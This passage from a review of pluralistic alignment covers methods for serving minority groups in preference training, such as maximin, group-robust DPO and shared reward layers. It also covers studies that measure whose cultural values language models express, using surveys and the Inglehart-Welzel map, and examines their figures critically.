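| One reward model, A twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, A six times as large | 55.0% | 48.0% |
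| One reward model, A ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Maximin training beat the most lopsided baseline by 12 points for group B without hurting group A. But Chakraborty and colleagues seem from their description to have trained the maximin model on equal numbers of both groups. If so, the fair comparison is with the second row, where the advantage shrinks to about 4 points for B and 1 for A. They used 50 test prompts, so a single answer can shift a win rate by 2 points.

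They also prove what they call an impossibility result. A model tuned on one pooled reward falls short of the best model for a given group, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as that group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. This is better evidence of the problem than of the remedy, because the proof measures the shortfall against a model made for that group alone. When two groups want opposite things, no single model, including a maximin model, can match both groups' ideals.

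### Maximin without a reward model

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO. Their method keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws one comparison, raises the weight of the labeller's group by an amount that depends on the model's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes a training step whose size depends on the group's new weight. A correction for the number of comparisons keeps small groups from falling behind merely because they supplied less data.

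They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, also abbreviated GRPO, which Ali and colleagues compared with DPO. In that method, a "group" is a set of answers, not people.

If the model cannot identify which group it is answering, the weights in the two-group example settle at 25% for group 2, without anyone having to find that value by hand. This is the point at which fixed weights flip the ranking. The model then scores A and B equally, which is also the maximin solution when scores are centred on zero.

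In synthetic tests, Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with weighting each group by the inverse of its size. When two groups were equally large but had different preferences, weighting by size had no effect, while their method reduced the worst group's loss. They also tested it on real opinions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. They tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with IPO, a close relative of DPO, the robust version improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries by shifting weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted badly from the start.

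For each question, the training data treated a country's most popular answer as the chosen one and a random alternative as the rejected one. A country that split 51 to 49 therefore looked much the same as a unanimous one. Ramesh and colleagues also included the country in the prompt, so the model could answer differently for each. The experiment shows that robust weighting can spread accuracy more evenly across countries, but not what happens when everyone must get the same answer.

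A high loss is also an unreliable sign that a model serves a group badly. Even a perfect predictor would have an average loss of 0.65 on group 1 in the example and 0.20 on group 2, because group 1's choices are much closer to an even split. If the prompt named the group, the method would keep adding weight to group 1, the lukewarm majority, even when the model had nothing more to learn about it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

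### When the minority is too small to learn from

A maximin rule cannot protect a group if the reward model for that group is wrong. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) reran the small film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that maximin training came close to parity only when the minority share was at least about 20%. Below that, the minority's reward model had too few judgements to learn from.

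Their remedy assumes that groups have something in common, so all groups share one layer of the reward model. This layer is trained on everybody's judgements to recognise a few general traits of an answer, such as brevity or correctness. Each group has only a short list of its own weights for how much it values each trait. Their theory also assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group. Under these assumptions, the error bound for a group's rewards shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's own part. For a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, that could make the bound up to ten times tighter, ignoring constants.

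They compared the two approaches on film reviews and on school mathematics. In the mathematics task, the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones, while both valued correctness. The table shows the average score that the trained model achieved by the minority's own standard:

| Minority share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared layer |
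|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin model trained on the true preferences, which a developer would not have in practice, reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The shared layer closed part of the gap with this model when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because they had enough data to do without the majority's preferences.

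The mathematics scores are erratic, though. Separate models did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so repeating the training might well move the crossing point. Mukherjee and colleagues also designed both tasks so that all groups shared a preference, for brevity in the reviews and for correctness in mathematics. A minority whose tastes have little in common with other people's would gain less.

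### What the majority gives up

Protecting one group does little harm to others when the groups want compatible things, as with short and positive reviews, but more when they want opposite things, so these experiments can understate the harm. In the two-group example, each member of group 1 loses 0.62 points in the switch from A to B. If group 2 is 20% of the population, its gains slightly outweigh group 1's losses, but if it were only 1%, the average person would lose 0.58 points. B is the maximin choice in both cases, because maximin doesn't take group size into account.

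How the developer draws the groups therefore matters a great deal. A dozen labellers who consistently reward insults could end up in a cluster of their own, become the worst-off group and pull the model towards insults. A minimum cluster size would exclude them, but it would also exclude a genuine minority of the same size. Ramesh and colleagues concede that optimising for the worst case may be too conservative, and they offer a setting that trades worst-case results against average ones. They leave open how to choose its value. Experiments alone couldn't settle that, because it depends on how much the majority should sacrifice.

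### Three aims for a model that serves several groups

A model that can tell its users apart can give them different answers. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims for such a model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate them in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a specified perspective. If asked to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it should answer consistently from that point of view. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as people in a population do. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in the same proportions. Overton pluralism calls for a single response that presents the range of views people hold, in this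 case all three.

The three aims require different behaviour in the two-group example. A steerable model answers A for group 1 and B for group 2. A distributional model writes A 53% of the time instead of almost always. An Overton model explains both answers and who prefers each.

A model can achieve one of these aims and fail badly at another. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups:

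| | People who choose A | Model's share of A |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the population as a whole exactly but has both groups the wrong way round, so it would look perfectly aligned to anyone who checked only the bottom row. The example proves that this can happen, not that it happens in any real model. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a claim that a model "matches public opinion" unless the test also covers each group separately.

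A model can also miss a view entirely while making only small errors in the totals. In another of their examples, members of a group choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only 10% of the answers, but it leaves out a view that one person in ten holds.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a clear aim and a measured human population to compare with. Nearly all dealt with steerable or distributional pluralism. Four dealt with Overton pluralism, all for populations as a whole, so they found no eligible work on presenting the range of views within a country or a smaller group.

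### Training a model to follow a group

The most direct way to follow several groups is to give each its own reward model and skip the maximin step. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, split equally between those who preferred concise answers, detailed answers, and technical, formal answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of held-out choices correctly. Sorting the raters into three clusters and fitting one model to each raised this to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6.

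The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The paper calls one group the majority and the others minorities, but each had 20 raters, so the low accuracy came from mixing incompatible tastes, not from one group outnumbering the rest. Gopinadh and colleagues also fitted simple logistic regressions rather than training a language model. Separate reward models help only if the system can identify which one to use for each user.

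Fitting a separate reward model takes a lot of data from each group. Zhao, Dang and Grover designed Group Preference Optimization (2024) to need only a few examples. It adds a small network to a language model and trains it on the preferences of many groups. Given a handful of a new group's preferences, the network predicts that group's answers to other questions. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues argue that such an add-on is awkward to fit into standard preference tuning, and they train an ordinary reward model for each country instead.

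One method starts from a global reward model, already trained on broad preference data, and continues its training on a country's judgements in PRISM. Most people everywhere reject an off-topic answer, so many of these judgements contain no information specific to the country. A filter therefore drops the pairs that the global model already ranks the same way as the country's labeller. A second rule gives less weight to extreme disagreements. In the basic setting, a pair keeps 61% of its weight if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.5 points higher than the chosen one, and 5% if the difference is 3 points.

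Oh and colleagues tested this on Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, starting from two different global models. The table shows the average accuracy in predicting the choices of people whose judgements were not in the training data:

| Method | Starting from OpenAssistant | Starting from Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
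| Training on all the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filter and weights, adjusted settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Oh and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points in their abstract, which matches Mexico's result with OpenAssistant. The average gain over ordinary training on the same data was 0.6 points, or 1.3 with adjusted settings. With Tülu 3, adding the filter made the result worse than no country training. PRISM has few participants from most of these countries, and 15% of them were set aside for testing, so a country with 40 participants would have six people in the test. Differences of a point or so could easily be due to chance.

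The filter worked better than dropping the same number of pairs at random, at least with OpenAssistant (63.7% against 60.3% in a separate comparison), so it evidently selects useful pairs. But the best version did not make the reward models much more distinctive. On pairs where a country's labellers disagreed with the global model, the reward models agreed with the labellers 27% of the time after ordinary training and 29% with the best version. With the filter alone, they agreed 63% of the time, but their overall accuracy was poor.

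The treatment of extreme disagreements is also debatable. Oh and colleagues reason that a choice that contradicts a strong global consensus is more likely to be an error or an outlier. That is sensible for careless clicks, but a country's firmest convictions, for instance about blasphemy or family honour, may also differ most from the global view, and the rule would then give them the least influence.

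The method looked much better on GlobalOpinionQA, where the similarity between the reward models' scores and people's survey answers averaged 89.7 out of 100, compared with 83.3 for Group Preference Optimization and 83.0 for the global model. However, Oh and colleagues ran this test only for Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, the countries in the survey data where their method had already done best on PRISM, and in Australia it scored slightly below the global model. They also didn't use the reward models to tune a chatbot, so we don't yet know whether one tuned this way would suit Chileans better.

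### Matching the shares of opinion

A developer who has survey percentages can teach a model how opinion divides more directly by training on them than by using pairwise comparisons. In Jo's *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), the loss for each question is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the survey shares. Jo used 1,506 questions from surveys of Americans and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Jo measured error as the average distance opinion would have to move along the scale of possible answers to turn the model's distribution into the real one. On questions the model had not seen in training, fine-tuning reduced the error from an average of 0.22 for the original model to 0.13. Making the original model's choices more random reduced it to 0.17.

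So a small model can learn to reproduce a population's divisions, including on new questions in the same field. But a similar model lost its creative ability when Jo trained it to match the answers of 100 respondents in the quiz show *Family Feud*. A developer would have to check for such damage before using this kind of training on a general assistant.

Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the main model unchanged and adds a small model for each of several communities. The main model can summarise the community models' answers, use the answer from the one that fits a request, or mix the answers in fixed proportions. These three methods correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. A mix meant to reflect the American electorate could use the shares of Democrats and Republicans as its proportions. Adding a community requires only one more small model.

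Jo criticises the assumption that each community model represents its community, which is hard to test. The proportions also need care because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, when all components have equal weight, splitting one view into two components increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. For example, two views with one component each get half of the answers each, but if the developer splits one view into two components, that view gets two thirds.

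### How models caricature groups

A model that responds to a group's name may be responding to a stereotype. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and the model gives supportive answers 50% of the time by default and 90% of the time when the prompt names the group. Naming the group moves the model's answers in the right direction but overshoots, so the gap from the group's real level of support grows from 10 percentage points to 30. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring the distance to the group's real answers with and without the group's name, and counting steering as a success only if the distance shrinks.

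Stereotypes from text are one source of caricature, and may explain Llama 70B's lopsided guess at women's ratings in the example from Occhipinti and colleagues. Preference tuning is another, and can caricature a group even when its preferences are measured perfectly. In the two-group example, 35% of group 1 prefer B. A reward model for group 1 alone scores A 0.62 points higher than B, and with OpenAI's penalty strength the ideal model would practically never write B for anyone in the group. Training a separate model for each group removes the averaging between groups but not within them.

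Training on survey shares, as Jo does, avoids this fault because the loss is smallest when the model answers B 35% of the time. A developer can also test for invented differences by including questions on which groups barely differ. A faithful model should answer these the same way whichever group the prompt names. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest rewording the label to see whether the answers depend on the phrasing. All of this requires real answers from members of the group, which become scarce as groups get narrower. A survey may include hundreds of women but only a few women over sixty of a particular religion.

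### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Most preference data has no group labels, and most users do not say which group they belong to. Clustering, as in maximin training, can stand in for labels if each person has made several judgements, since one is seldom enough. In the two-group example, somebody who picks B once still has a 60% chance of belonging to group 1, because that group is much larger. If the same person picks B on three similar pairs, the chance that they belong to group 2 rises to 83%.

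In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) cluster the users in 1,300 emotional support conversations, where users sought help and rated the replies. They keep two copies of a language model, assign each user to the copy that better predicts that user's conversations, train each copy on its own users, and repeat the assignment and training. New users can then go to whichever copy fits them better. Fu and colleagues report better predictions of satisfaction, particularly for underrepresented users.

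Their minority is not a social group, however. To describe the data, they counted users as a minority if no more than 60% of their ratings were high, which applied to 18.6% of conversations. These users preferred emotional support to practical advice more clearly than the rest. They gave high ratings to 44% of emotion-oriented replies and 33% of advice-oriented ones, compared with 94% and 91% among the majority. But these users may have received worse replies, or had problems that no reply could solve.

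The same doubt applies to any groups that an algorithm finds. Chakraborty and colleagues' method sorted users perfectly, but the users were simulated and had cleanly separated tastes. Gopinadh and colleagues' clustering, also tested on simulated raters, only partly recovered the three true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Among real people, the clearest division might be between those who like long answers and those who like short ones. Training that protected the worse-off of these two clusters could leave a religious or ethnic minority no better off, because its members would be spread across both.

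## Whose values do models trained mostly in English express?

In January 2022, OpenAI wrote that English instructions had biased InstructGPT towards the values of English-speaking people, but it had not compared the model's values with anyone's. Researchers have since made many such comparisons, usually by giving models questions from opinion polls. Their results are mostly consistent about which way models lean, but not about where any particular model stands.

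### Giving a model a questionnaire

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares the survey answers of a model made by Anthropic with those of people in many countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including the letters that label the answers, so these probabilities can be compared with the share of a national sample that picked each answer.

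They score the similarity between a model and a country on each question as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, then average over the questions. If P is the model's probability for an answer, Q is the share of people who chose it, and M is the midpoint between P and Q, the distance is

√( ½ · sum of P · log₂(P/M) + ½ · sum of Q · log₂(Q/M) )

where both sums run over all the answers. The expression under the root is called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when model and country match exactly and 1 when they have no answer in common.

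In one question, respondents chose whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. The table shows the resulting similarities, assuming for simplicity that everyone else chose democracy, along with the scores a coin toss would get.

| | Chance of choosing the economy | Similarity to Americans | Similarity to Russians |
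|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | 1.35% | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Russians | 83.1% | 0.63 | 1 |

The model is much closer to Americans than to Russians, but the two populations are closer to each other than either is to the model. An even split between the two answers would be closer to both populations than the model is. The score depends on how a model spreads its probability as well as on which answer it favours, and Durmus and colleagues note that models tuned on human feedback tend to put too much probability on one answer. Comparing one model's scores for different countries is therefore more informative than comparing different models' scores for the same country.

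Averaged over all questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its developers had trained it mainly on English text and used human feedback mostly from North Americans, although they had also given it written principles that encouraged other perspectives. Its answers could still differ widely from those of Americans. About 31% of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%.

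A few months earlier, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, had compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, using a set of 1,498 Pew questions they named OpinionQA. Their similarity score accounts for the order of the answers, which the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores. Suppose everybody in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. A score based on the Jensen-Shannon distance would be 0 for both.

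All 60 groups were more similar to the overall American population than any model was. The models OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers. The differences between groups were fairly small, though. The last of the OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for the very conservative. On religion, its answers were closest to those of conservatives. It usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer, so it didn't resemble any real group very closely.

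Santurkar and colleagues note that the favoured groups resemble the InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey. OpenAI has not published who labelled data for its commercial models, so the researchers do not claim that the labellers caused the pattern.

### Thanksgiving in Chinese

These questionnaires were in English, which might itself bring out an English speaker's answers. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, in English and ten other languages, to list ten items of a given kind, such as public holidays, songs, books or mountains. An item earned a point if it belonged to the culture of the language of the question, even if it also belonged to other cultures. New Year's Day therefore counted in every language, but Thanksgiving counted only in English.

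The English lists scored 7.3 out of 10 on average, and the lists in other languages 1.4. When the researchers asked for public holidays in Chinese, ChatGPT named the Lunar New Year, but also Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day. ChatGPT's English lists did not score low, as international lists would have, although an international list would be a reasonable answer to a request that didn't specify Chinese holidays. The newer models in the study did no better. The average for other languages was 3.1 with text-davinci-003 and 1.2 with GPT-4.

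Wang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT two questionnaires, one on values and one on politics, in English and five other languages. On the World Values Survey's two dimensions, its answers in the other languages were on average 0.39 away from those of people who speak the language, but only 0.10 away from those of English speakers. The corresponding distances on the political test were 0.25 and 0.20, and in Hindi and Indonesian its answers were closer to those of local people than to those of English speakers.

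### How ten questions become a map

The best-known results come from the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places countries on the two dimensions already described: from survival values to self-expression, and from traditional to secular-rational values. Each country's position rests on ten survey items:

- happiness, trust in other people, and whether the respondent has signed a petition;
- the importance of God, respect for authority, and national pride;
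- whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable;
- an index of priorities for the country, and an index of the qualities that children should learn.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 individual responses. They first put the ten items on a common scale by subtracting each item's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of the items that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. The two best sums, after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, are the map's dimensions. A standard formula rescales them:

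horizontal position = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its people's positions. To place a model, the researchers asked it the ten questions, standardised its answers with the human means and standard deviations, and applied the same weights. They told the models to answer as "an average human being" and averaged the results over ten variants of that phrase for every model except GPT-3.

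The two dimensions capture only 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so respondents with very different opinions can share the same point. A country's point also averages the answers of people who disagree, while a model's point comes from repeated answers that vary little.

In its updated form, the study covers five OpenAI models released between 2020 and May 2024. Tao and colleagues found all five close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The table gives the two nearest countries they report for each of four models, and the most distant one:

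| Model | Nearest countries (distance) | Most distant country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10) |

Only one of the nearest pairs includes an English-speaking country, so this evidence suggests that OpenAI's phrase "English-speaking people" was slightly inaccurate. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed on the traditional-secular dimension, with no trend over time.

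Tao and colleagues note that Mohammad Atari and colleagues also found GPT models closest to Western cultures in a 2023 comparison with the World Values Survey. Tao's team suggests three possible reasons for the lean towards self-expression: the English prompts, the mix of training text, and the values of the US-based development team. Their study cannot separate the three, because all five models had the same developer and answered in the same language.

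### GPT-4 in Iran

A model's position relative to national cultures can change with the questionnaire. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. The survey scores a culture on six dimensions, including individualism, acceptance of unequal power and avoidance of uncertainty. Each model completed it 50 times, with the randomness of its answers set to the maximum. Luther and Brown then compared the model's average scores with published scores for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States, and summed the differences on all six dimensions to measure its distance from each country.

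| Model | Nearest of the six countries | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 |

The eighth model, Mistral Large, was not close to any of them. The two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were the furthest from China, at an average distance of more than 40 points per dimension.

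Luther and Brown conclude that a model's alignment reflects its training data rather than its developer's country. The DeepSeek results are evidence against the developer's country as an explanation, but Luther and Brown did not examine any model's training data. Their finding that a model is "nearest to the United States" is also limited because they compared only six countries. A model whose answers matched those of Finland or Australia would still have been assigned to one of the six. Tao and colleagues had placed GPT-4 near Australia and New Zealand and far from Muslim-majority countries such as Jordan, whereas in Luther and Brown's study its nearest country was Iran.

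One reason may be that a few questions largely determine the scores. On 10 of the 24 questions, the average answers of all the models, with and without a country in the prompt, stayed within about one point of each other. Luther and Brown attribute most of the difference on each dimension to one or two questions. The researchers also had to add a constant to each dimension so that its midpoint fell at 50, and a different constant would have moved every model relative to every country.

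*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension, unlike the real national scores. A country that really is near the middle will then look well represented, even if the model has learned nothing about it. The study therefore adjusts for this clustering when it measures a model's error for a country.

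### When the format matters more than the country

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked whether such surveys measure anything stable. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and changed only the format. In one test they reversed the order of the answers, and in another they asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of the 15 countries compared.

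They also looked for cultural preferences outside surveys, by having the five models judge 600 pairs of job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o rewrote the letters in each pair to have contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking a model to explain itself before giving a rating changed its preference between long-term and short-term values far more than any other variation. Preferences also changed when the prompt described the model as a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

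Some of these results are less serious than they seem. A career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things from a letter, and a person asked to give reasons may also reconsider. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that people's survey answers also change with the format, but they did not measure how much those answers would shift under the same changes. The result from reversing the order of the answers is harder to explain away, because a respondent with a settled opinion should give the same answer whichever end of the scale comes first.

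The second question was whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The researchers sorted 65 countries into clusters by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then tried to recover the same clusters from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did little better than chance, both on the real national scores and on the scores that models produced when told to answer for those countries. This is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from a short questionnaire, whether people or models answer it, but it does not show that models are less coherent than people.

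The third test measured steerability, meaning whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. Depending on the prompt, the average gap between models and people was 1.9 or 6.1 times the average gap between people of different countries.

Khan and colleagues end with an example of a finding that depended on the response format. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between two options and reported that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o would treat people of all nationalities equally, since a model can learn that "no preference" is the proper thing to say, but it does show that the ranking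 of countries depended on leaving that option out. Khan and colleagues say their results should not be taken to mean that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid.

### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied this criticism to the cultural map itself. They gave its ten questions to twelve models, calibrated against 88 countries. Nine are small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in May 2026, so the study does not cover flagship models released since then.

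For each model and question they calculate a noise-to-signal ratio (NSR):

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first, σ_seed, measures how much a model's answers vary when the researchers repeat the same prompt ten times with different random seeds. The second, σ_prompt, measures how much they vary across 30 versions of the instruction before the question, with ten phrasings each in a neutral, friendly and combative tone. The denominator, σ_culture, is the spread of the twelve models' average answers.

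Suppose a model rates how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. If its answers vary by 0.5 between seeds and by 1.0 between prompts, and the average answers of different models vary by 1.2, the ratio of variation within the model to variation between models is (0.5 + 1.0)/1.2 = 1.25. A reader could not reliably distinguish this model from the average one by asking the question once.

| Model | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular (+) | Questions with NSR above 1 |
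|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
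| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 4 of 9 |

Noise exceeded signal on 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question for which the researchers could calculate a ratio. The largest shift from tone alone was in Mistral-7B, which moved 2.4 units on the map, a shift Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.1 units.

The last two models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model tuned for Arabic, always declined the one on national pride. Attitudes to these subjects are among those that best separate countries on the map, so training a model to avoid controversy also makes its values harder to measure.

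Rewording a question to get round a refusal is not safe either. Nguyen and Ahmad at first reworded the question about God because AceGPT would not reliably answer the original. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten. When they restored the original wording, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

A model can answer consistently without its answers being meaningful. GPT-4o-mini answered very consistently, but it is three units away from the larger GPT-4o, which is further than tone moved any model. The question on homosexuality looks reliable for the set as a whole because several models always give the maximum rating of 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating from its first one under 25 of the 29 other prompts, though the difference was usually small.

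### What the noise ratio leaves out

Some of the 49 pairs may be above the threshold only because Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, which they describe as conservative. If the two are independent, their variances should be added instead of their standard deviations. The combined noise in the abortion example would then be √(0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.12, and the ratio would fall to 0.93, below the threshold. The tests also err in the other direction by understating the randomness of the three commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers could not vary the seed at all and recorded σ_seed as zero.

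More importantly, the "signal" in this ratio is the difference between models, not between countries. Suppose every model rates homosexuality between 8 and 9 out of 10, while the average in some country is 3. The models differ so little that ordinary noise could push the ratio above 1. We could not tell which model is the most tolerant, but we could be quite sure that all of them are more tolerant than that country's average. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust a ranking of models, but not enough on its own to doubt that they share a bias.

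The table shows such a bias, with all ten models that have a position on the self-expression side of the map, whether their developers are American, French or Chinese. Three are versions of Qwen and two are versions of GPT-4o, so the ten are not independent evidence, but random noise would still be unlikely to put them all on the same side. Even the largest effect of tone could not have moved Mistral-7B across the middle, because 3.66 minus 2.41 is still 1.25. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved models further towards self-expression and secular values.

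The ten models are divided on the other dimension, with four on the traditional side and six on the secular side, and scores from −1.72 to 3.96. Tao and colleagues also found their models divided on it, so the map supports only half of the common description of language models as secular and Western.

### Beer after prayer

If the lean came only from questionnaires, it should disappear when models do other tasks. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tested 16 models with unfinished Arabic sentences from social media. In 250 of them, the context was unmistakably Arab. For instance, one writer praises her Arab cooking and then names the dish she made that day. The researchers removed the dish and compared the probabilities each model gave to Arab and Western dishes in its place. They did the same for names, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and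 sports clubs, using a list of 20,368 items.

The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave the Western item a higher probability. It should be close to 0 for sentences with an Arab context, but most models scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as on sentences with no cultural clues. A model that ignored culture altogether would score 50%, so the result is better evidence that models fail to use an Arab context than that they favour Western things. The effect on an Arabic speaker can be much the same. In the example that gave the paper its title, models suggested alcohol when given a sentence about going for a drink after prayer.

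The slant was clearer in stories that models wrote in Arabic, which more often described characters with Arab names as "poor" and those with Western names as "wealthy". Stories about Arab characters also tended to open with their birth into a poor and modest family. When Naous and colleagues trained models to classify sentences as positive or negative, nearly all the models misclassified positive sentences as negative more often if the sentences contained Arab names or items.

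Models trained only on Arabic text also scored well above 0 on the unfinished sentences, although usually lower than the multilingual models. To find out why, the researchers built simple word-frequency models from six Arabic text collections. Arabic Wikipedia produced the most Western results, mainly because so many of its articles are about Western subjects, while local newspapers and tweets produced the least Western ones. Text crawled from the web was also rather Western, perhaps because much of it is machine translation. Training a model only on Arabic text can therefore still expose it to a lot of Western content.

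A model's choice of names and dishes does not show which values it expresses on moral questions such as abortion, though. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 21 models gives more direct evidence. Nearly all the models' written answers to everyday requests expressed secular-rational and self-expression values, so the lean towards self-expression also appears in ordinary advice, at least in English.

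### Is the questionnaire to blame?

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the map is imprecise and that a model's position on it depends at least as much on the survey as on the training data. If training data were the main cause, they reason, models built for other cultures should move towards those cultures. But the Chinese Qwen models stayed on the self-expression side, and AceGPT did not end up among Arab countries.

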